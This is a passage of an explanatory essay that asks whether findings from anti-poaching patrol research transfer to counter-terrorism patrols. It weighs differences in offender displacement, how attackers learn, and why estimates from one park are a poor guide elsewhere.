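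A patrol can still help when offenders move elsewhere. If poachers move from a breeding ground to a place with few animals, the park benefits. But a planner who counts only the drop in poaching at the breeding ground will overstate that benefit.

### From snares and tickets to planned attacks

The findings about patrols apply to counter-terrorism more easily than the findings about offenders. A lost passenger or a distress call interrupts an officer whatever crime she is there to prevent. Officers who get bored at a quiet station will probably also get bored at a quiet terminal. Any agency that learns only from what its own patrols find will get a distorted picture.

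Some terrorists may also resemble poachers in how they learn about patrols. About a quarter of the American plots described earlier took 20 days or less to plan. Those plotters could have known about only the most recent patrols, so a model in which offenders respond to the last few weeks of patrols may fit them better than one that assumes they know the exact odds of a patrol.

A poacher can easily move his snares a kilometre, but a group that has spent months preparing an attack on one building loses much of that work if it switches targets. An and Tambe therefore assume that such attackers stick to their plans. Before the group settles on a plan, though, it can compare targets across a whole country, so protecting one site may displace an attack much further than a patrol displaces a poacher. Field studies that look for displacement within a few kilometres would not detect this.

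Hijackers may also learn from failure differently than poachers do. A lost snare costs a poacher about a dollar, and he can try again, but a failed hijacker is usually dead or in prison. His organization may still learn from the attempt, but it will have far fewer attempts to learn from.

The number of attackers also matters. Rangers in a park with many poachers can do well by predicting what poachers do on average, but an airport has to withstand the one group that attacks it, and that group may be nothing like the average. Researchers still tend to plan for a careful attacker in such cases. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) assumes that careful planning is likely to precede high-impact attacks, and allows for an adversary who knows the patrol policy but not the patrol's current location.

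Poaching research gives reasons not to apply its estimates to other settings. *Expand or better manage protected areas* (2025) suggests that highly mobile poachers who hunt valuable species in open country may respond more to enforcement than people who set snares for food in dense forest. Kong and colleagues train a separate model for each park because poaching patterns differ too much to combine the data. If estimates from one Ugandan park are a poor guide to another, there is little reason to apply them to terrorists at airports.
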